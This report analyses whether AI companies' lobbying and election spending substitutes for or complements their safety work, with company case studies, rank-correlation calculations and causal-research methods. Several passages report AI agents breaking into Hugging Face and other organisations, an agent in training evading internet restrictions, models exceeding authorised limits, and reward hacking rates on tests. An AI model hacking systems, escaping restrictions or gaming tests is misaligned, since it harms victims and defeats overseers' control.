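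That month Anthropic also filed an S-1, the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its stance on safety as a business risk in the filing. The company also warns, in passages quoted by Lansing, that rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. This is only weak evidence that the company is making a sacrifice, since companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

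Anthropic's history fits the sincere complement explanation most easily. A company that wants strict rules for everyone, but thinks it would fall too far behind if it acted alone, would fund a campaign for regulation and drop its most burdensome unilateral promise. The commercial complement explanation fits almost as well, because the same steps would make rivals share the burden of caution. Substitution is harder to reconcile with $40 million for a group that wants stronger laws, though the timing doesn't rule it out. Common cause is also possible, since growth funded the political spending while competition made the pledge harder to keep.

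### OpenAI

OpenAI closed its best-known safety team, Superalignment, long before the 2026 election campaign. It created the team in July 2023 to research how to align superintelligent AI, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 the company closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small "mission alignment" team, which largely explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

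A company can close a safety team without doing less safety work, because it can move the team's members elsewhere. OpenAI has not published the headcounts that would show how much safety work it lost.

OpenAI's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in 2024, but the timing of its two safety team closures that year only partly supports substitution. When the Superalignment team closed in May, SB 1047 was still moving through the California legislature, so a company trying to avoid a strict law had reason to keep a famous safety team. The departure of the team's leaders is also a simpler explanation for that closure than the bill. The October closure came a few weeks after Newsom vetoed the bill, as substitution would predict.

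OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much like the exception Anthropic had widened six months earlier. The revision also removed mass persuasion from the main risks tracked under the framework. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president helped fund, launched four months after the revision. The Future of Life Institute has since recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises on safety.

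In February 2026, a dispute arose over what OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Gallagher, this rating should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

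OpenAI's conduct changed more visibly after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

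In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

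These pauses are better evidence of safety effort than any framework, because OpenAI lost time and probably revenue by making them. They also show that an incident can override a company's plans. But stopping a system that has just broken into other people's computers is close to the minimum response, and a pause shows little about how much a company normally spends on prevention.

A common cause best fits OpenAI's record in 2026, because the same incidents led it to halt training and gave it more to discuss with officials. Substitution remains possible, since visible restraint might persuade legislators to wait. The pauses are also consistent with either form of complement. OpenAI had already paused training when it asked Congress for mandatory rules on 9 September, and it may have wanted them because it feared another incident or wanted competitors to bear similar costs.

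### Google

Google has increased its federal lobbying only a little since 2023, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it too had weakened its pledge to pause. Evidently, a company can weaken such a pledge without rapidly increasing its lobbying budget.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of those reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. They may judge the changes more harshly than average, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' frameworks.

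Competition could explain why four companies with different politics moved in the same direction. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, an explanation that does not depend on any change in political spending.

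Google has also faced questions about whether it follows its safety framework, which it first published in May 2024 and later extended to cover manipulation and misalignment. The framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

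When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety checks. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If she is right, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro. Google may still have tested the newer model properly in private, so the criticism of its disclosure is stronger than the criticism of its testing.

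Google's record fits the common-cause explanation, with competition as the shared pressure, but it provides little evidence about spending because Google's spending has changed so little. Substitution remains possible, since trade associations that Google belongs to opposed state safety bills while the company weakened its own promises. The record lacks Google's safety headcount over time and a dated account of who decided to weaken the pause pledge.

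### Meta

Meta's published safety work improved while its political activity expanded. In 2025 it published its first safety framework and set up its state election committees. It then rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute credits Meta with explaining more fully how it identifies risks and with offering a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks.

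Meta gained one of its two places only because xAI fell, so the rise in rank overstates its improvement. The reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a critic from disparaging it, which they thought undermined its whistleblower protection policy.

Legal requirements may explain some of the progress. The institute observes that Meta and its main American rivals published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta had opposed several of the proposed rules, so its framework may have improved because some of its lobbying failed. If so, it would be wrong to credit its political spending with the improvement just because both rose at about the same time.

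In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta appears willing to accept some delay for safety without supporting rules that would impose the same delay on all developers.

Meta improved its documents but also opposed safety bills, which is compatible with substitution. Its behavior also fits a common cause, because new laws gave Meta reasons both to write a framework and to spend money on state politics. Neither complement explanation easily fits its lobbying record. Without figures for Meta's safety staff or testing budget, there is no way to tell whether the work behind its framework also grew.

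### xAI

xAI promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months late by Gallagher's count.

That version included an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it can act on its own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That could mean that xAI made it more honest, or that the company aimed only to get the score under the limit.

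As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have safety staff the reviewers didn't know about, but it has given outsiders little reason to think so.

Elon Musk's politics do not fit the usual explanations well. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, when xAI had published no framework, although the bill would have cost xAI more than rivals with established testing programmes. That counts against commercial complement. The lack of visible safety work counts against sincere complement, unless Musk wanted the law because he did not trust developers to act without one. Substitution also fits poorly, because a company trying to avoid regulation through promises would have had good reason to publish them on time. Under common cause, safety effort should have grown with the company, and there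 is little sign that it did.

Musk's election spending, most of it unrelated to AI, doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Testing them properly would require comparable lobbying totals for xAI and the size of its safety staff at known dates.

### After the Hugging Face attack

The table compares how several companies responded to the July attack, listing each company's known safety steps beside the change in its lobbying spending from the second quarter to the third. The attack happened between 11 and 13 July, so nearly all of the third quarter's lobbying came afterwards. The table includes the chip maker Nvidia for comparison.

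| Company | Known safety steps after July | Change in lobbying spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training and shelved a release | +28% |
| Anthropic | Halted external cyber tests, paused some training and moved engineers to security, reliability and privacy | +7% |
| Meta | Delayed a model | -2% |
| Nvidia | Not comparable | +54% |

The spending totals alone are not good evidence that the attack led any company to spend more on lobbying. OpenAI's spending increased, but it had already risen by 20 per cent in the previous quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed from 26 per cent to 7 per cent. Nvidia had the largest increase, although its systems did not carry out the attack. Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby, including export controls, so the attack may still have affected some companies' spending.

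OpenAI's lobbying topics changed more clearly. For the second quarter, Axios lists copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. In the third quarter, according to Infobae, OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models, frameworks for overseeing safety, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. It had lobbied on cybersecurity before the attack, but the third-quarter topics were much more specific and more closely related to what had gone wrong.

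The attack had less visible effect on Anthropic's lobbying agenda, which already included cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter. For the third quarter, Infobae mentions children's online safety, chip exports, the electricity costs of data centres and a presidential order that renamed AI "superintelligence". Because Anthropic was already lobbying on safety, it had fewer safety topics left to add, so a count of new topics would understate its interest in safety.

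Anthropic's safety work changed. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is one of the few measures of effort from any developer based on staff numbers rather than promises, and moving engineers off products has an obvious commercial cost.

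Anthropic's move of 150 engineers to reliability, security and privacy may have added less security work than the total suggests. Reliability work keeps a service running for customers, and a company would pay for it even if it cared nothing about catastrophic risk. If 100 of the engineers went to reliability and 25 each to security and privacy, only 25 would have joined the work of preventing break-ins. Anthropic would need to publish the split, and say how long the engineers stayed, before anyone could compare the move with its lobbying.

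On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Its response may therefore owe more to its own failures than to OpenAI's. The attack was public knowledge, but OpenAI and Anthropic had much more direct reasons to act than Google, Meta or xAI. It would be especially informative to know how Google and xAI changed their internal testing, because a large response from companies with no known part in the break-ins would suggest a general fear of accidents or regulation.

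The events after July fit common cause well at OpenAI, where an accident changed both the safety work and the lobbying agenda, but they do not rule out substitution. The Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave both companies reason to look more careful as well as to be more careful. If the engineers return to product work as soon as the investigation ends, while the technical danger remains, substitution will become the more convincing explanation.

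## A correlation across companies, worked through

Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the two companies that spent the most on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 had the lowest safety scores, but the companies that had increased their lobbying fastest had the highest. The rank correlation with safety scores is −0.8 for lobbying dollars and +1 for growth in lobbying. These are original calculations from public figures, not results from a study. They show only that the sign of the correlation depends on choices, such as how to measure lobbying, that can't be resolved from the data.

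### The figures

| Company | Lobbying, first half of 2025 ($M) | Lobbying, first half of 2026 ($M) | Growth | Safety score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.27 | 3.53 | +178% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.18 | 2.22 | +88% | 2.28 |
| Google | 6.20 | 6.47 | +4% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 13.80 | 13.09 | −5% | 1.32 |

The safety scores come from the Future of Life Institute, which graded Google DeepMind rather than the whole of Google. The institute used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the scores cover nearly the same months as the latest lobbying totals.

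Axios (2025) gives the lobbying totals for the first and second quarters of 2025. The 2026 totals for Google and Meta also come from Axios, and those for Anthropic and OpenAI match the half-year figures in PYMNTS.

Other sources give different figures for some of these inputs. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2025 at $920,000 instead of $910,000, which barely changes its growth. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $4.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Oversight (2026), and $5.3 million in the second, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech’s Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet spent $7.8 million in the first half of 2025, so its spending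 grew by about 21 per cent. With these figures, Alphabet would still rank second by dollars and third by percentage growth.

### The rank correlation

Spearman's coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when they are identical, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other. The formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

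| Company | Lobbying rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18, and n(n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60. The coefficient is therefore 1 − (6 × 18)/60 = −0.8.

The companies rank in the same order by percentage growth in lobbying spending as by safety score: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta. Every difference in rank (d) is zero, so the coefficient is +1. Measuring growth in dollars and using Alphabet's total instead of Google's lowers the coefficient to +0.8, because Alphabet's spending grew by $1.6 million and OpenAI's by only about $1 million.

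The companies' ages alone could explain both results. Meta and Google built large lobbying operations long ago, so they rank high by dollars and low by growth. Anthropic and OpenAI started lobbying recently and spent very little at first, so even a modest increase is a large percentage.

### How often chance would do the same

With only four companies, we can calculate exactly how likely a strong correlation is to arise by chance. Holding the lobbying ranks fixed, we can assign the four safety ranks in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, all equally likely if the two rankings are unrelated.

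| Coefficient | Number of orderings |
|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 1 each |
| +0.8 or −0.8 | 3 each |
| +0.6 or −0.6 | 1 each |
| +0.4 or −0.4 | 4 each |
| +0.2 or −0.2 | 2 each |
| 0 | 2 |

Of the 24 possible orderings, 8 (33 per cent) give a coefficient of at least 0.8 in either direction, and 2 (8.3 per cent) give a perfect +1 or −1. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. With only four companies, even a perfect correlation can't meet that standard in a test that allows for both directions.

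A researcher who had predicted a positive link beforehand could count only the positive orderings. A perfect +1 would then pass the significance test, because it would occur by chance 1 time in 24, or 4.2 per cent. But the competing explanations for a link disagree on its direction, so nobody had good grounds for that prediction.

Testing several measures makes it even easier to find a strong correlation by chance. If someone compared five unrelated rankings with the safety scores, the chance of at least one correlation reaching 0.8 in either direction would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent. Real measures of lobbying overlap, which lowers that figure but does not eliminate the problem.

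The correlation of −0.8 is correct as a description of these four companies in these six months, so the test matters only for claims about AI developers in general.

### Using the actual amounts

Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between companies. The ordinary correlation coefficient, r, is calculated from the amounts themselves, and for lobbying dollars and safety scores it is −0.92. That is still not statistically significant, because with four companies r must be at least 0.95 in either direction.

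The threshold comes from the statistic t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)). For seven companies, t must reach 2.571, which corresponds to an r of about 0.75. For the nine companies in the institute's index, the required r is about 0.67. These thresholds assume roughly bell-shaped data, which is doubtful when Meta spends twice as much as the next company, so the count of orderings is the safer test.

Statistically significant correlations from small samples also tend to be exaggerated. Suppose the true correlation among developers is 0.4. A study of seven companies could report a significant result only if the correlation in its sample was 0.75 or more, nearly double the true value. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 companies, far more than the number of leading AI developers.

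### Adding xAI

One more company is enough to erase the negative result. xAI's safety score of 0.65 is the lowest of the American developers. No separate lobbying total for xAI appears in these tallies, but X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls, reported $190,000 in each of the first two quarters of 2026. If that $380,000 stands in for xAI's lobbying, the company comes last in both rankings. Its d is zero, Σd² stays at 18, and n(n² − 1) rises to 120:

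1 − 108/120 = +0.1

The ordinary correlation drops from −0.92 to −0.05. X's lobbying is an imperfect substitute for xAI's, since it covers social media rules and leaves out Musk's other businesses. But xAI would still rank last in dollars spent unless its true total exceeded OpenAI's $2.22 million.

Adding xAI also lowers the positive coefficient for growth, from +1 to +0.7. X's lobbying rose by about 12 per cent from $340,000 in the first half of 2025, more than Google's or Meta's.

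The other four companies in the index are Chinese or French. Their lobbying in Washington would be a poor measure of their political activity at home, so adding them to the sample would not improve the comparison much.

### Other periods and other measures of safety

For the original four companies, the negative correlation with lobbying dollars is fairly stable over time. OpenAI spent more than Anthropic in 2024, so that year's lobbying order is the exact reverse of the 2026 safety order and the correlation is −1. For the first half of 2025, it is −0.8, or −1 if OpenAI's total includes the $150,000 its non-profit arm spent in the second quarter. For the whole of 2025, Alphabet spent $16.62 million and OpenAI $2.99 million, according to Issue One. Meta spent more than Alphabet, and Anthropic slightly more than OpenAI, so the correlation is again −0.8.

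The correlation changes little when safety is measured differently. Wang and colleagues' scores on the White House commitments have a correlation of −0.8 with lobbying in 2024, the year their evidence ends. OpenAI now leads in the institute's risk assessment domain. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google comes second, but the correlation between scores in that domain and lobbying in the first half of 2026 must be −0.8 or −1.

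Tests of the models themselves are less consistent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. In a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's close behind. Google can therefore rank last or first among the companies named, depending on the test and which of its models the testers chose.

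These results measure products rather than how much work went into them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures products, by how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company might do well on either measure with a small safety team and a good technique.

The stability of the negative result also depends on counting all lobbying, not just lobbying about AI. The filings are consistent with all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying being about AI, but less than 17 per cent of Meta's and less than 34 per cent of Google's. In that case, Anthropic would rank first in AI lobbying and OpenAI second, and the coefficient would be +0.8 or +1.

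### Lobbying compared with revenue

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, an average of $775,000 a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, 172 per cent more than that average. As a share of its revenue, though, its lobbying spending fell steeply.

| Company and period | Lobbying ($M) | Revenue ($M) | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.72 | 386 | $1,865 |
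| Anthropic, 2025 | 3.1 | 4,585 | $676 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 3.53 | 16,286 | $217 |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 2.11 | 16,960 | $124 |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 2.22 | about 12,300 | about $180 |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 1.53 | 10,000 | $153 |

Anthropic's lobbying spending per dollar of revenue fell by 82 per cent from 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 comes from its IPO filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives the same figure after rounding. The third-quarter revenue figure comes from an amended filing, covered in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and replaces an earlier press figure of $16.8 billion.

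Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* points out that the company has historically counted gross sales through cloud partners, although the partners keep part of the money, so its reported revenue may overstate what it keeps. That can't plausibly explain the fall in the ratio. For the third-quarter ratio to equal the 2025 ratio, Anthropic's true revenue would have to be about $3.1 billion, less than a fifth of what it reported.

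The comparison with OpenAI is much less reliable. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue figure comes from an unnamed source quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's first-half figure is estimated from the growth rates in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, which were about 18 per cent in the second quarter and 50 per cent in the third. On these figures, Anthropic spent more on lobbying per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, and OpenAI spent more in the third quarter. But if Anthropic's revenue, calculated the same way as OpenAI's, was more than 19 per cent below the reported figure, Anthropic spent more per dollar in both periods.

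Dividing by revenue also reverses the correlation for 2025. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue that year, according to PYMNTS (2026), so it spent at least $217 on lobbying per $1 million of revenue, against Anthropic's $676. Meta and Alphabet each had revenue of more than $150 billion, so both spent less than $180 per $1 million. Anthropic therefore ranks first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta and Google in an uncertain order. The coefficient with the 2026 safety scores is +0.8 or +1, depending on which of the two ranks third, instead of −0.8.

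Dollars spent on lobbying are the better guide to how much influence a company can buy, because a lobbyist costs about the same whether the client is rich or poor. The ratio of lobbying spending to sales is closer to a measure of how much priority the company gives lobbying, but it falls automatically when sales grow faster than the company can hire lobbyists.

### Election money under two attribution rules

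If only company money is counted, Anthropic's election total is $40 million and OpenAI's is zero. If executives' gifts to AI groups are included, the totals are $41 million and $25 million. Google counts as zero either way, because no large gift from Google or its executives to such a group is known.

Meta's total is missing. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of Meta's two committees pledged "tens of millions". The table gives the correlation coefficient between spending and safety scores for different possible Meta totals.

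| If Meta gave | Company money only | Executives' gifts included |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $25 million | +0.32 | +0.8 |
| $25 million to $40 million | +0.32 | +0.4 |
| More than $41 million | −0.32 | −0.2 |

If we count only company money, OpenAI and Google tie at zero, so each gets a rank of 3.5, the average of third and fourth place. The coefficient is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

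The choice of attribution rule moves OpenAI from joint last to second or third in the ranking. It also changes the strength of the correlation between election money and safety, but the sign depends on how much Meta gave. Under both rules, the correlation appears positive if Meta gave $30 million and negative if it gave $50 million.

Under a stricter definition of "election money", even Anthropic's gifts would not count, because of the limits the company says apply to their use. Meta would then be the only one of the four companies with its own election spending, and the coefficient would be −0.77 however much it spent. A looser definition would credit OpenAI with the $50 million from its investors Andreessen and Horowitz, putting OpenAI, at $75 million, ahead of Anthropic. The coefficient would then be +0.6 if Meta gave less than $41 million, zero if it gave between $41 million and $75 million,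 and −0.4 if it gave more.

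## Methods that could show cause and effect

No known study has tested whether political spending changes how much an AI developer does for safety. Researchers have studied similar questions about polluting companies, lobbying firms and corporate charities, and some of their methods give much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation does. Most of these methods rely on an event that changed political influence for some people or companies but not for others.

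A company may give money to a politician to buy influence or because the two already agreed, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 review by John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter on this basic difficulty. Anthropic's gifts to a group that shares its views on regulation could likewise result from its approach to safety, cause later changes in it, or both.

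### Comparing many companies

In the late 2000s, Congress debated several bills to limit greenhouse gases. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) studied which companies lobbied on them. The study matched lobbying reports to emissions for 1,141 companies from 2006 to 2009, which gave 3,194 yearly observations. Companies lobbied on climate change in 460 of those observations.

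The researchers first estimated how likely each company was to lobby on climate. They then estimated how much the lobbying companies spent, adjusting for size, debt, sector and year. Their equation included both emissions and emissions squared, to allow for a curved relationship between emissions and spending. The relationship was U-shaped, with the cleanest and dirtiest companies spending more than those in the middle. According to Bertrand and colleagues, Richter found a similar pattern in 2016 for social responsibility in general.

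A straight-line correlation can miss a U-shaped pattern. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and spend $5 million, $2 million, $1 million, $2 million and $5 million on lobbying. The correlation is exactly zero, even though spending falls and then rises as the score increases.

The paper puts the bottom of the curve at 0.80 million tons of emissions, which seems to be a mistake. The researchers measured emissions on a logarithmic scale relative to the sample average, and the figures for the largest emitter imply that 0.80 million tons is that average. With the published coefficients of −1.01 for emissions and 0.31 for emissions squared, the lowest point is 1.01/(2 × 0.31) = 1.63 units above the average, or about 4 million tons. The curve is still U-shaped, but the electricity company PG&E, a leading example of a clean lobbyist in the paper, emitted 4.26 million tons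 and so falls near the bottom. In a separate analysis of the most polluting sectors, the lowest point is closer to 10 million tons, which puts PG&E on the clean side.

A more serious limit for AI is that Delmas and colleagues asked whether emissions affect lobbying, while the question about AI developers is mainly whether lobbying affects safety. They used the previous year's emissions because this year's lobbying can't change last year's pollution. But emissions change slowly, so last year's figure may partly reflect lobbying from years before. They acknowledge that companies may choose their emissions and lobbying together.

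In *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) used political donations by companies' executives and lobbyists to infer which side the companies took. They classified a company's climate lobbying as more likely to oppose climate action if these donations went mainly to Republicans, and as more likely to support it if they went mainly to Democrats. Companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate action and $195,000 for it. Those with carbon-intensive businesses spent more opposing climate action, and those with more green innovation spent more supporting it.

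Party donations would be a poor guide to AI lobbying because Leading the Future and Public First each support candidates from both parties. A researcher could instead record which of these two networks a company's executives fund, but few executives have given to either.

The small number of developers is a bigger obstacle. Fitting a U-shaped curve requires estimating three values (its height, slope and bend), so five developers would leave only two spare observations, even before controlling for developer size. More than 500 organisations lobby on AI, but most don't train their own models and have no comparable safety work to measure.

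Another method is to compare members of a voluntary programme with non-members. *When corporations take credit for green deeds* (IR Impact, 2018), an opinion piece by academics, describes two such comparisons. In one, members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made less progress in cutting toxic emissions than non-members. In the other, electric utilities in the US government's Climate Challenge programme cut greenhouse gas emissions no more than other utilities did.

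The same comparison for the White House accord of September 2026 would have very few non-members. Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign, and one company is too few to serve as a comparison group. Companies also choose whether to join, and those with poor records may gain the most from the good publicity.

### When a lobbyist loses a connection

Researchers cannot assign political influence at random, but elections and retirements sometimes change it in ways that are close to random. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress. When a senator left office, the lobbyists who had worked for that senator brought in 24 per cent less revenue.

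The working-paper version covers 1998 to 2008 in half-year periods. In those years, 233 lobbyists lost a connection, 88 to a senator and 145 to a House member. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared each lobbyist's revenue with the same person's earlier revenue, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent. They also compared lobbyists who lost a connection with others tied to the same party and chamber whose former employers stayed in office. At the median, losing a senator cost a lobbyist's practice about $182,000 a year.

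The timing makes a causal explanation convincing. Revenue showed no clear trend before the senator left, fell in the next half-year and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The drop also depended on the politician's power. It was 36 per cent for senators on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent for those on Appropriations, while the departure of politicians outside the most powerful committees had no detectable effect. The average effect for House members was small and not statistically significant.

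An AI study could use the same kind of event. Suppose one of Northfold's lobbyists used to work for a senator who oversees technology policy, and the senator retires. Northfold loses some influence, but its rival Southmere does not. The retirement doesn't make Northfold's models more dangerous or change the law for either company. If Northfold's safety effort then rises relative to Southmere's, its political influence had probably been a substitute for safety work. If it falls relative to Southmere's, influence and safety work had probably supported each other.

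Lobbying reports provide some of the necessary data because they list lobbyists' former government posts. For example, one of the lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026 had just left as deputy chief of staff to a House member, so a researcher could study what happens when that member leaves Congress.

The method may work less well for clients than for lobbyists, though. A lobbyist who loses a connection loses revenue because clients pay less or go elsewhere. But if a client quickly hires a better-connected replacement, it may lose almost no influence, and the method then couldn't show how losing influence affects the client's safety effort.

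### Market reactions to a bill

The Waxman–Markey bill would have created a national system of tradable permits for greenhouse gases. It passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate in 2010. Economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how much lobbying reduced its chances of becoming law, according to *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a page by Meng's research group, emLab.

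emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes how the researchers used a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would become law and the price of a bet reflected the bill's perceived chances. They then checked whether each company's share price rose or fell when the bill looked more likely to pass. Suppose Northfold's shares fall by 0.5 per cent, beyond any general market movement, when a bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points. Passing the bill would then be expected to cost Northfold 0.5/0.10 = 5 per cent of its value. This method shows which companies would gain or lose from a bill without relying on what they say about it.

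Meng and Rode compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying on the bill and found that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. They then estimated the combined effect of all the lobbying, using a mathematical model in which companies compete to influence a policy. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 per cent to 42 per cent.

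They also estimated the cost of that 13-point drop. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that they started from an earlier estimate that the bill's failure cost $467 billion worldwide. Thirteen per cent of that is about $60 billion.

The 13-point estimate is less certain than the list of winners and losers, because it depends on the model as well as the share prices. McMahon notes in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that the data left out private companies and advocacy groups, although listed companies accounted for about 86 per cent of lobbying spending on the bill. Meng and Rode also couldn't be sure how much the bill was affected by other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority.

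For AI, the method would work best for measuring which companies a bill threatens. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when California considered SB 1047. Alphabet and Meta did, but a compliance cost of $100 million would be only 0.005 per cent of the value of a $2 trillion company, far too little to detect in a daily share price. Anthropic's planned share sale would let researchers apply the method to a company whose value depends almost entirely on AI. They would still need a separate measure of the company's safety effort, because share prices would reflect what investors expected a law to cost.

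### Giving as a form of influence

Some spending that looks like social responsibility is political. Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much, using data from 1998 to 2014 on 324 charitable foundations of large American companies.

The researchers measured a legislator's relevance to a company by counting the overlap between the issues in the company's lobbying reports and the legislator's committees. If a company lobbied on banking, for example, members of the committee that handles banking counted as relevant to it. When committee seats changed and a House member became more relevant to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. The researchers controlled for lasting ties between a foundation and a district, and for anything that changed all foundations' giving to that district at once.

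They compared this response with that of corporate PAC contributions, which they assumed were entirely political. A 10 per cent increase in a legislator's relevance went with about 6.4 per cent more PAC money but only 0.4 per cent more charity. If the political part of charity responds as strongly as PAC money and the rest doesn't respond at all, the political share is:

0.040 / 0.637 = 6.3 per cent

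Applying the 6.3 per cent estimate to the about $18 billion that corporations gave to charity in 2014 gives $1.13 billion, more than double what PACs gave candidates in the 2013–14 election cycle. This assumes that a committee seat raises the payoffs from PAC money and charity equally. If it raises the payoff from PAC money twice as much, the estimate doubles to 12.6 per cent.

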